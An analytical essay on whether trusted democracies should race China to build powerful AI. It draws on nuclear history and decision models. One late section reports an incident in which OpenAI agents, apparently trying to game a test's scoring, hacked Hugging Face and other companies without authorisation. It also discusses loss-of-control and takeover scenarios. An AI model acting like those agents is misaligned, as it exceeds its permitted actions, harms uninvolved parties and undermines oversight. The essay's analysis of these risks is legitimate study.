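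Many of the people who make this argument would gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used the threat of China to seek military contracts, tighter export controls and lighter regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's second inauguration, the head of Scale AI, which sells to the military, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". These financial interests are a good reason to have someone else check the premises, though people with money at stake can still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* complains that this checking hasn't happened. Its writer, a former evangelical,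 compares Anthropic's papers on China to religious doctrine because he thinks the company is unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

The claim that somebody will build the technology anyway is easy to accept if it means only that one country can't prevent it alone. Even Bauschard, one of Amodei's sharper critics, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But the trusted-builder argument also depends on the claim that no ban could stop both countries, which is much more doubtful. Anyone who uses the argument against a treaty has to show first that the treaty would fail.

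People can also start a race by believing that one is under way, an objection *Against Aschenbrenner* makes to *Situational Awareness*. If governments accept that they are racing for superintelligence and that national survival depends on it, they'll spend heavily, classify the research and stop talking to each other. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that he didn't invent the rivalry, since China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. That's fair, but planning to lead an industry is very different from racing to build a decisive weapon, and Transformer reports evidence that the American account of China's AI goals is mistaken.

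When one side slows down unilaterally, the other may slow down too. Amodei has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training their own systems on those models' answers. If he's right, some Chinese progress depends on American progress. *America First* discusses a rough estimate of what lay behind a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and suggests that coordinated pacing by American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though its author calls this speculation.

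There is also an older moral objection, that people aren't excused for building a dangerous technology just because somebody else will build it if they don't. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Suppose a scientist accepts a job developing chemical weapons. He admits that the work is bad, but says that if he refuses, the employer will hire somebody equally good. If only outcomes matter, he seems to have a point, since his refusal would change little except who gets the job. But if people are also responsible for what they do themselves, he has no excuse, just as a hired killer isn't excused because his client would have hired someone else.

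Glover took outcomes seriously and didn't dismiss the excuse entirely. But anyone who relies on it has to consider all the effects of taking the job, including the example it sets for others. Those effects can be large in a race, because each competitor is the "somebody else" in the other's excuse. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his skill at his own specialty within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies' models would improve and end his career even if he slacked off. An American engineer could say the same about DeepSeek, and both may be right about each other, even though their work together brings about the outcome they call inevitable.

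Amodei has a better answer to Glover than the scientist does. The scientist says his choice makes no difference, whereas Amodei thinks it matters enormously who builds powerful AI, even if somebody will build it whatever he does. That gives him a positive reason to build, so he doesn't need the scientist's excuse. But this reason holds only if the democracies would use the technology better. Someone like James Chadwick, who simply thought the atomic bomb was inevitable, can't appeal to it.

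### How much would the winner gain?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, thinks Amodei has asserted, but not shown, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He wants to know what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, cars and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October.

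In his view, a gap would matter if it changed what one side could do to the other. If China had a system able to attack American weapons and power stations through their computers, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage. A country wouldn't gain such an advantage by moving up one place in a ranking of chatbots. He also points out that even with a model that scores well on a test, somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield.

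Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence would accelerate every field of science and technology at once, so a country that had it could soon design better factories as well as better drones. If he's right, today's advantages in minerals or manufacturing might not count for much.

Bauschard responds that if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep all those things aside, there's little reason to assume the United States would still control it. He accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming that China's AI will obey its government. That's a little unfair, because Amodei says explicitly that the Chinese projects might lose control and that they'd be dangerous even if they didn't. Still, Bauschard has found a real tension in the argument. As the technology becomes more powerful, it matters more who gets it first, but it also becomes harder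 to believe that anyone can build it safely in a hurry.

The history of the bomb gives mixed evidence on how much building first matters. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the race mattered during the Second World War, when Germany or Japan might have got the bomb first. He is less sure that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. From 1945 to 1949, when only America had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin.

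Someone who thinks being first matters can answer this example in two ways. First, the United States had few bombs in those years and no wish to start another war, so it never tested what a monopoly could do. Second, AI may help to design better AI, whereas atomic bombs don't help to design better bombs. Amodei suggested in early 2025 that a temporary lead in AI might become a lasting one for that reason. A laboratory six months ahead could use its better systems to get a year ahead, then two years.

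The case for letting the trusted side build first depends on the other side being unable to catch up by copying. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* calls the American lead fragile, with the best Chinese models only months behind, and doubts that moving first will be decisive as the technology spreads. Aschenbrenner worries about theft for a similar reason. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies them has the whole system. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but it still had to build its own reactors and factories.

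A large technological lead doesn't always decide a war. The United States had overwhelmingly better technology than the Taliban, but it left Afghanistan after 20 years with the Taliban back in power. Most wars are over limited aims, and the side that cares more can outlast the side with better weapons. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, if it could do what Aschenbrenner expects, but it is stronger for technology that exists now, so a Chinese company's slightly better model in October wouldn't be a reason to panic.

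### Would the rival use it worse?

The dictator's character matters most here. The evidence that China's government represses its own citizens is strong, and more capable AI could let it watch and control them much more closely. There is less evidence about how it would treat other countries if it had a decisive advantage, because it has never had one. Its conduct abroad may be a better guide to that than its type of government. Even so, if one of the two must have the advantage, many people would reasonably prefer that it be the United States.

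But China can make the same argument about America. If the two countries' positions were swapped, Chinese companies would be about six months ahead of American ones, as far as anyone can tell. They would have become secretive, and the few Americans still working there would report rumours of far stronger, unreleased systems. Beijing would refuse to discuss limits on AI and say that the world is lucky the technology will be in responsible hands.

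Few people in Washington would find that reassuring. Some members of Congress would probably call for sabotage, or for an ultimatum backed by force, before the Chinese lead became impossible to reverse. They would care little whether Chinese leaders believed their own intentions were good.

Chinese officials and state media already sound rather like the Americans in this example. The weekend Amodei's essay came out, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article accusing "hostile forces" of using AI to wage a propaganda war on China and threaten its political system. He named two American models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and claimed that people were using them as weapons, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said scaremongering, confrontation and ruthless rivalry would only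 disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest.

The state newspaper China Daily saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. It compared the agreement among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). It added, "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." The Russian state outlet Sputnik's reprint of a Chinese report, *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), quotes experts who were blunter.

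These are official statements, written partly for effect. China Daily also leaves out Amodei's third step, which is to seek agreement with governments like China's. But Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expressed similar distrust when he wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared that a few companies would keep the best systems for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with weak ones.

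Two sides can make the same argument without being equally right, as when a burglar and a householder each say that the other can't be trusted with a gun. Americans can vote their government out, take it to court and read about its failures in the newspapers. People in China can't do these things in any comparable way, so there is reason to trust the American government more.

Trusting one side more is a reason to want it to win, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen if that side tries. The argument won't persuade China, which will respond to what it believes about the United States. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner once told an interviewer that the survival of both the CCP and liberal democracy was at stake in AI. A Chinese official who believed him would have a strong reason to race. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning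 that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could. A large American lead might therefore make war more likely by giving China a reason to act soon.

Another objection is that governments change while the technology remains, so people who trust today's government with superintelligence also have to trust its successors. This is especially a problem for Trump's guardrail, a strong and smart president, because that president leaves office and somebody else gets the same powers. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield such power, Quartz reported.

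Defenders of the democracies can say that their main advantage is that voters can remove a bad president, whereas a bad dictator may stay until he dies. This is a strong point about ordinary politics, in which presidents and dictators alike need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. The point is weaker if AI systems could do those jobs, because a leader might then no longer need these people's cooperation.

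Trusting "America" with a monopoly on superintelligence means trusting whichever Americans control it, who might be a president, a general or the head of a company. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, alongside loss of control. Some of the people who started the Allies' atomic bomb project wrongly trusted their governments to use the bomb only as a threat.

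Amodei's coalition is a partial answer, since several democracies might restrain each other. The rules he wants at home are another. In a June 2026 essay he called for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These proposals strengthen the argument but also change it, because people would then rely on inspectors and legal limits rather than on the builder's good character.

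### Can the trusted side win by trying?

The United States is well placed to win the AI race. China's top models trail the American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and money. The Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

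Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, finds that most of the advantages that supposedly let China catch up are weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

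America's chance of winning also depends on timing. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period for AI will fall in 2027 and 2028, when China's main chipmaker will still be catching up. The forecasters think China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if America enforces its export controls properly. They agree that China will be in a strong position if the crucial period comes in the 2030s instead. So anyone who expects AI to advance more slowly should be less sure that America will win.

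This evidence supports the claim that America *can* win, but it also means that hurrying is less valuable. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of staying ahead at a careful pace and a 90% chance at full speed. Going faster then improves its chances by 10 points, and only that gain can be weighed against the extra danger. People who defend a race tend to compare an American victory with a Chinese one, as though any slowdown would guarantee that China wins.

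Amodei accepts this logic up to a point, which is why he wants to use some of the lead to work on safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer American lead, to allow more time to manage the risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But a lead improves safety only if somebody eventually uses it for that purpose. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American policy implies that a larger lead is always better. If so, a country that keeps widening its lead in order to slow down later could end up never slowing down.

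A government doesn't need an exact number, which her critics could say is impossible to name because nobody knows how fast China would catch up. It could say in advance, for instance, that with a measured lead of nine months it would let its companies spend three months on testing.

### Is winning safe enough?

The trusted side also has trouble controlling AI. Amodei's main example of the danger involves an American company. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

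This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing risks that Chinese ones would run. He knows far more than outsiders about what his own company does, and American companies may well be more careful than their Chinese rivals, but they could still not be careful enough. Chinese leaders at least say they see the danger. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, and Chinese regulators have called for monitoring in case it doesn't. These statements don't show how Chinese laboratories behave, but they make it harder to assume that only one side cares about the risks. Some people go further than Amodei and think a race would be suicidal for whoever won it.

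Amodei thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on controlling AI before it reaches critical levels, they could greatly reduce the risk. It is unclear whether the American lead is long enough to give them that time.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States is eight months ahead. If Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, American laboratories can delay for just under eight months and stay ahead. But if Chinese laboratories lose half a month for every month of American delay, because they rely partly on copying American models, the lead shrinks by only half a month each time and the Americans can delay for almost 16 months. In general, a lead of *m* months allows a delay of up to *m*/(1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the share of each month's delay that passes on to the follower. In the 16-month case, America could take Amodei's one extra year and stay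 ahead, but it couldn't take two.

To get more time than that, the United States would have to slow China down as well, either by force or by agreement. Tighter chip controls might do it by force, though they'd also confirm what China Daily says about American motives. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would threaten to throttle China's progress to get an agreement. But he doesn't think China will accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States can't expect to get a deal and keep its whole lead.

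## What if the technology could destroy everyone, whoever builds it?

In the fourth version of the thought experiment, the weapon may destroy everyone, including its builders. Neither a lead over the dictator nor the builders' good character then offers any protection. Physicists faced this possibility in 1942, when one of them asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

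An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which heavy nuclei such as uranium's split apart. Fusion, which powers the Sun, joins light nuclei. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and a few other physicists met in Berkeley to work out the theory of the bomb. Teller was already thinking about a far larger one, in which the heat of a fission explosion would start fusion in a container of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then wondered whether the same heat could start fusion in nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

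*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, a member of the Berkeley group and an authority on fusion in stars. Bethe remembered that Oppenheimer got quite excited, called the reaction a terrible possibility and left to tell Arthur Compton. Bethe said that he himself worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that Teller was soon convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he got back.

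A match can burn a small patch of a damp log, but the fire goes out if the patch loses heat faster than it makes it. Similarly, a fusion fire in the atmosphere could spread only if fusion released energy faster than radiation carried it away. Nuclei all carry a positive charge, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide very hard. In extremely hot air, some of them would. But hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to most of that radiation, so the energy escapes.

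Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in report LA-602, finished in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Physicists had also worked on the problem before the test. Wherever the three were unsure, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger. For example, they assumed that every hard enough collision between two nitrogen nuclei would make them fuse. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

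At its smallest, the margin was uncomfortably thin, with the loss only about 1.6 times the gain. In a comment that Horgan prints, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that the margin gets this thin only at tens of billions of degrees or more, whereas the centre of the Sun is at tens of millions. According to the summary of the report in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to such a temperature. The electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering. Compton's own Nobel Prize-winning work on this kind of interaction therefore helped to show that his fear was unfounded.

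Bethe (2020), a 1946 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later put online, makes a simpler argument based on stars. Conditions inside a star favour nuclear reactions more than conditions in the air around a bomb do, yet reactions there are still very slow. The Sun would take several million years to use up its carbon if nothing replaced it.

LA-602 still ended by recommending more research, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Other physicists repeated the calculation in 1951, at Teller's request, and again in the 1970s, and reached the same conclusion. The 1970s group found that the oceans could burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a bomb far bigger than anyone could build.

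### Compton and the slavery of the Nazis

Compton was on holiday at a lake in Michigan when Oppenheimer came to see him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe's account puts it in 1942, which fits better with the meetings in Berkeley. The public heard about the visit in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

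According to Buck, Compton had also decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth turned out to be more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

There are good reasons to doubt the limit. LA-602 gives no probability, and Bethe later wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also thought the idea still haunted Compton in 1959 because Compton had never seen the calculations. If that's right, it's hard to see how Compton could have compared them with a limit. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The line about the Nazis is in the memoir too, so it was probably Compton's own view, whatever he said to Buck.

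Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the time he gave his interviews and played down how much worry remained in 1945. Just before the first test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the senior scientists watching, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

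Hitler didn't like the idea either, if his armaments minister Albert Speer remembered correctly. In his memoirs, Speer says he asked Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of keeping a chain reaction under control, and got no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star, Speer writes, though he sometimes joked about it. Speer was a convicted war criminal writing decades later, and this risk wasn't why Germany gave up on the bomb. But his story is believable, because even a ruthless man who wants to rule the world has a selfish reason not to destroy it.

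So Compton and Hitler could both see ignition as a reason to stop. Compton considered Nazi rule intolerable, but he thought extinction would be so much worse that even a tiny chance of it should outweigh a much larger chance of living under the Nazis.

### Is domination better than annihilation?

Philosophers argued about the same choice during the Cold War, once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. In 1958 Bertrand Russell said he wanted nuclear disarmament by agreement, but that if the Soviet Union refused all reasonable terms, he would rather the West disarmed alone, even if that led to Communist rule. Sidney Hook, a fiercely anti-communist American philosopher, attacked this view, and The New Leader magazine published their exchange.

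Russell detested the Soviet government. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, he was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Ten years later he thought no better of the Soviets, but a war might now end civilisation or even the human species. He argued that tyrannies eventually end, and that people had recovered even from the conquests of Genghis Khan, but that extinction would be permanent.

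Hook thought Russell's choice between war and surrender was a false one, because he expected the West to avoid both as long as it was clearly willing to fight. But if the West announced that it would surrender rather than fight, the Soviet Union would have no reason to sign a fair treaty, because it could get everything it wanted by waiting. Hook also denied that survival is the highest good, and thought a free person should be ready to risk death rather than accept life on any terms.

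Hook was right about the bargaining, but his policy depends on deterrence never failing. Even a 1% chance of nuclear war each year would add up to about a 40% chance of at least one war in 50 years.

In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), the philosopher Douglas Lackey compared nuclear policies by the harm each could be expected to cause. An America without nuclear weapons would be more exposed to Soviet attacks and threats, but a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than a war in which both sides fired most of their missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the weapons brings a 2% chance of a war that kills a billion people, while giving them up brings a 10% chance of an attack that kills 50 million. The expected deaths are 20 million if America keeps its weapons and 5 million if it doesn't. Reasoning of this kind led Lackey to conclude that it would be better to disarm unilaterally.

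Gregory Kavka replied in *Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament* (1983) that Lackey was too optimistic about how the Soviet Union would treat a disarmed America. If the chance of an attack in the example is 50% rather than 10%, disarming leads to 25 million expected deaths, and it's better to keep the weapons.

In earlier work, Kavka had also suggested that when nobody can make these estimates reliably, and every policy risks a disaster of roughly similar size, a country should choose the policy least likely to lead to any disaster. So if Soviet domination is more likely after disarmament than nuclear war is under deterrence, the country should keep its weapons, even though war would be worse.

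It's doubtful that domination and extinction are similar enough for this rule to apply. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who gives much weight to that will probably side with Russell. But Russell's argument relied on tyrannies eventually ending. A dictatorship with superintelligence could perhaps last indefinitely, because it could watch everyone and wouldn't need soldiers who might disobey. People who fear this have a better reason than Hook had to treat domination as comparable to extinction.

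### Racing towards something nobody can control

Hook also had the option of deterrence, which may not exist with AI. A country can keep nuclear missiles in silos and frighten its enemies for decades without launching one. But if developers can't control a superintelligence, the danger starts when they build it, even if they only mean to keep it in reserve as a threat.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, based his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* on this point. He objects to plans like Amodei's for a coalition of democracies to win the AI race. Tegmark thinks companies are much closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it. He calls the race a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser. He wants governments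 to set safety standards that rule out uncontrollable systems but still allow AI tools for particular jobs, such as medical research.

If he's right, the two countries are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If building means losing control, each side does worse by building, whatever the other does, so each can stop without trusting the other. In the discussion that followed his essay, Tegmark argued that the United States and China could each hold back without a treaty, because neither government wants to hand its power to a machine. He thinks each should forbid uncontrollable AI at home for its own sake, and then both would have a reason to stop everyone else.

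This works only if both governments believe it. A reader asked Tegmark what America should do if China's leaders wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, and whether he would then support a race. He replied that leaders hadn't yet understood their own interests, and blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what America should do if China's leaders never change their minds.

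In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman suppose, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. A country about to lose would then have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader. Both countries would have a reason to skip safety work, which would make loss of control more likely. Even if the democracy won safely, a few people at home would end up with enormous power, which could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect. All three dangers grow with the power that superintelligence would give the winner.

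They conclude that the situation is closer to a stag hunt, so both countries would rather have a ban that works than a race. This is a strong reply to anyone who says superintelligence is decisive and treats the race as an ordinary contest. But it shows only that racing is very dangerous. A determined supporter of racing could accept everything in the paper and still think a Chinese superintelligence would be worse, or that China would never really hold back.

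A Lowy Institute piece describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. According to the piece, the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everybody shares it while only the winner gets the prize. That isn't quite right, because sharing a risk with eight billion people doesn't make it any smaller for the country taking it. Racing makes sense here mainly if the rival is almost certain to build the technology anyway, so that stopping wouldn't make anyone much safer.

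### How likely is a catastrophe?

Many AI researchers take the risk seriously. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey of thousands of them by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was between 15% and 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

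These figures are opinions rather than measurements, and they can double depending on how the question is worded. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recently compared the risk from AI with the ignition problem in a comment on a petition to slow AI down. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran the test anyway, and he fears that competition with China will lead people to take similar risks. Physicists were actually worried about nitrogen, and before the test most of those who had studied the problem thought they had ruled out a fire. They could do this because they understood the forces between nuclei well and could compare a bomb with the stars. Nobody has an equation for what a superintelligence would do, and there's no natural example to compare it with.

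AI developers have now seen systems act outside their limits, in the July attack on Hugging Face and in the milder incidents at other companies. Smith says the agents in the July attack were trying to cheat on a test by hacking various companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

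The incidents show that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never approved, that many agents can do so together, and that the victims may be people who took no part in the test. A leading company lost control of agents for a while, so it would be odd to keep calling loss of control purely theoretical.

But they don't show how likely extinction is. The agents attacked computers, and there's no sign that they meant to harm people. To wipe out humanity, a system would have to do far more, including resist people determined to shut it down. The test was also about hacking, so the agents had every reason to use those skills. A sceptic can fairly say that the companies found the failures, investigated them and can now fix them, as engineers do after an accident. Someone more worried can reply that engineers have to survive an accident to learn from it, and they might not survive one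 caused by a more capable system.

Sceptics have stronger arguments than the small scale of the incidents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They think developers can keep control with methods engineers already use, such as monitoring AI systems and giving each one access only to what it needs. If they're right, superintelligence as people usually imagine it is the wrong thing to plan around, and the fourth version of the thought experiment doesn't apply to AI.

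Other people, including Amodei, accept the danger but think it's solvable. Their view isn't the fourth version either, because if careful people could build superintelligence safely and careless people couldn't, it would matter a lot who built it first. Trusting one side to build it safely would then be a reason to prefer that side. But anyone who makes this argument still has to show that their side would be careful enough during a race.

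The ignition scare shows that brilliant scientists can briefly fear the end of the world over something that turns out to be impossible. They can also be wrong when they reassure people. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in it would hardly react.

### How much risk is worth taking?

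Suppose that the democracy can build first or hold back. Let *p* be the chance that the technology destroys everyone if anybody builds it, and *r* the chance that the rival builds it if the democracy holds back. Extinction is *k* times as bad as living under the rival. If the democracy builds first, it avoids the rival's rule but faces the full risk *p*. If it holds back, it faces that risk only if the rival goes ahead, but if the rival does so and everyone survives, the rival dominates. Comparing the two, the democracy should build when

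*p*/(1 − *p*) < (1/*k*) × *r*/(1 − *r*).

The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which building first is still the better choice.

| Chance that the rival builds if we hold back | Extinction 10 times as bad as the rival's rule | Extinction 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Someone who accepts the survey's lower median of 5% and thinks extinction is 10 times as bad as the rival's rule should build if the rival is more than about 34% likely to go ahead alone. If they think extinction is 1,000 times as bad, they should build only if the rival is more than 98% likely to. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in 100,000 would build in every case in the table. These people might disagree about what to do even if they had the same opinion of China's government.

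The limit that Buck attributed to Compton implies an extreme view of extinction. Suppose Compton thought that Germany had an even chance of getting the bomb if the Allies stopped. To stop over a three-in-a-million risk of extinction, he would have to think extinction was more than 300,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Some people do think that, because of all the future generations who would never live. But someone with that view should also refuse to build superintelligence at a 5% risk of extinction, unless the rival was practically certain to build it.

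The acceptable risk depends heavily on how likely the rival is to go ahead alone. If extinction is 10 times as bad, the acceptable risk is 47% when the rival is 90% likely to build and about 1% when he's 10% likely to. A verifiable ban is valuable because it could lower that likelihood. Convincing the rival that the danger is real could also lower it, which is why Smith wants both China and the sceptics at home to be "properly scared".

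The model leaves out at least two important things. It assumes that the risk is the same whoever builds the technology, but a race could raise it. Suppose the rival is certain to build if he isn't raced, with a 10% risk of extinction, and extinction is 10 times as bad as his rule. Racing him is then worth it only if the risk stays below 19%. The model also treats holding back as permanent. If Amodei is right that a year or two of safety work would help a great deal, a country could hold back until the risk was lower and then build, though it would still have to worry about what its rival did in the meantime.

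## Does a worse rival favour racing or a ban?

A government that fears its rival can try to keep a dangerous technology out of his hands by building it first or by agreeing with him that neither of them will build it. A worse rival would do more harm if he won a race or cheated on a ban. His wickedness can therefore support either course, though many people assume it strengthens the case for building first. Which course it favours depends on how likely he is to get the technology first under each.

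### A simple comparison

The numbers here are an invented illustration rather than a published model, and they measure how good each outcome is for the democracy. Its own safe success is worth 1, and a disaster that ruins everyone is worth 0. The rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much worse a side rates the rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the democracy doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it rates the rival's success as low as disaster. A ban that both sides keep is worth *r*.

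In a race, let *d* be the chance of disaster and *w* the democracy's chance of winning. On average, racing is worth

(1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *w*)*e*).

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding disaster. The second is 1 minus the product of the harm from the rival's success and his chance of winning.

Under a ban, let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats and gets the technology first. If he does, he runs the same risk of disaster. The ban is worth

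(1 − *q*)*r* + *q*(1 − *d*)(1 − *e*).

Suppose that *d* is 0.1, *w* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.9.

| | No enmity (*e* = 0) | *e* = 0.5 | Full enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ban, *q* = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Ban, *q* = 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ban, *q* = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

With these numbers, a democracy that doesn't mind who wins is indifferent between racing and a ban. As enmity rises, the ban becomes increasingly better than racing if *q* is 0.1 and increasingly worse if *q* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.3, the two remain equally good at every level of enmity.

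The turning point is 0.3 because that is the rival's chance of winning the race, 1 − *w*. Enmity lowers the score of only one outcome, the rival's safe success, so it counts more against whichever course makes that outcome more likely. If the rival has a 30% chance of succeeding in a race and a 10% chance under the ban, greater enmity strengthens the democracy's case for the ban.

This means that confidence in winning counts against a ban, but hatred of the rival does not. A democracy that was 95% sure of winning would need a ban that left the rival less than a 5% chance. One that thought the race was even could accept a ban that left the rival any chance below 50%.

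The choice also depends on *r*, the value of a kept ban. Someone who expects the technology to cure diseases and end poverty might put *r* at only 0.8. If *q* is 0.1 and there is no enmity, the ban is then worth 0.81 and racing is worth 0.90. The two are equal at *e* = 0.5, and at full enmity the ban is worth 0.72 and racing 0.63. So this person should race if the rival's enmity is below 0.5 and sign a ban if it is higher.

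A worse rival can also favour racing. If nothing is lost under a ban that is kept (*r* = 1) but the rival has an even chance of cheating successfully, the ban is better against a mild rival and racing is better once *e* passes about 0.28. Changing *r* moves the point at which the better choice switches, but the direction of the switch still depends on whether *q* is above or below 1 − *w*.

Enmity hardly matters for someone who thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as living under the rival, because their *e* on this scale is only 0.1. Racing is then worth 0.87, and the ban is worth 0.86 even if *q* is 0.5. A small change in the risk of disaster would outweigh that difference, so this person should spend much more time on *d* and *r* than on the rival's character.

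### When a worse rival also cheats more

The table treats enmity and cheating as separate, but they may go together. A dictator who murders his critics may also be more willing to break a treaty, in which case *q* should rise with *e*.

Suppose *q* rises steeply with enmity, so that *q* = 0.1 + 0.4*e*. Racing and the ban are then equally good at *e* = 0.5, where *q* is 0.3. Above that, racing is better, and at full enmity it scores 0.63 against 0.45 for the ban. But if *q* rises gently, so that *q* = 0.1 + 0.1*e*, it never exceeds 0.2. The ban is then better against any rival with enmity above zero, and at full enmity it scores 0.72 against 0.63 for racing.

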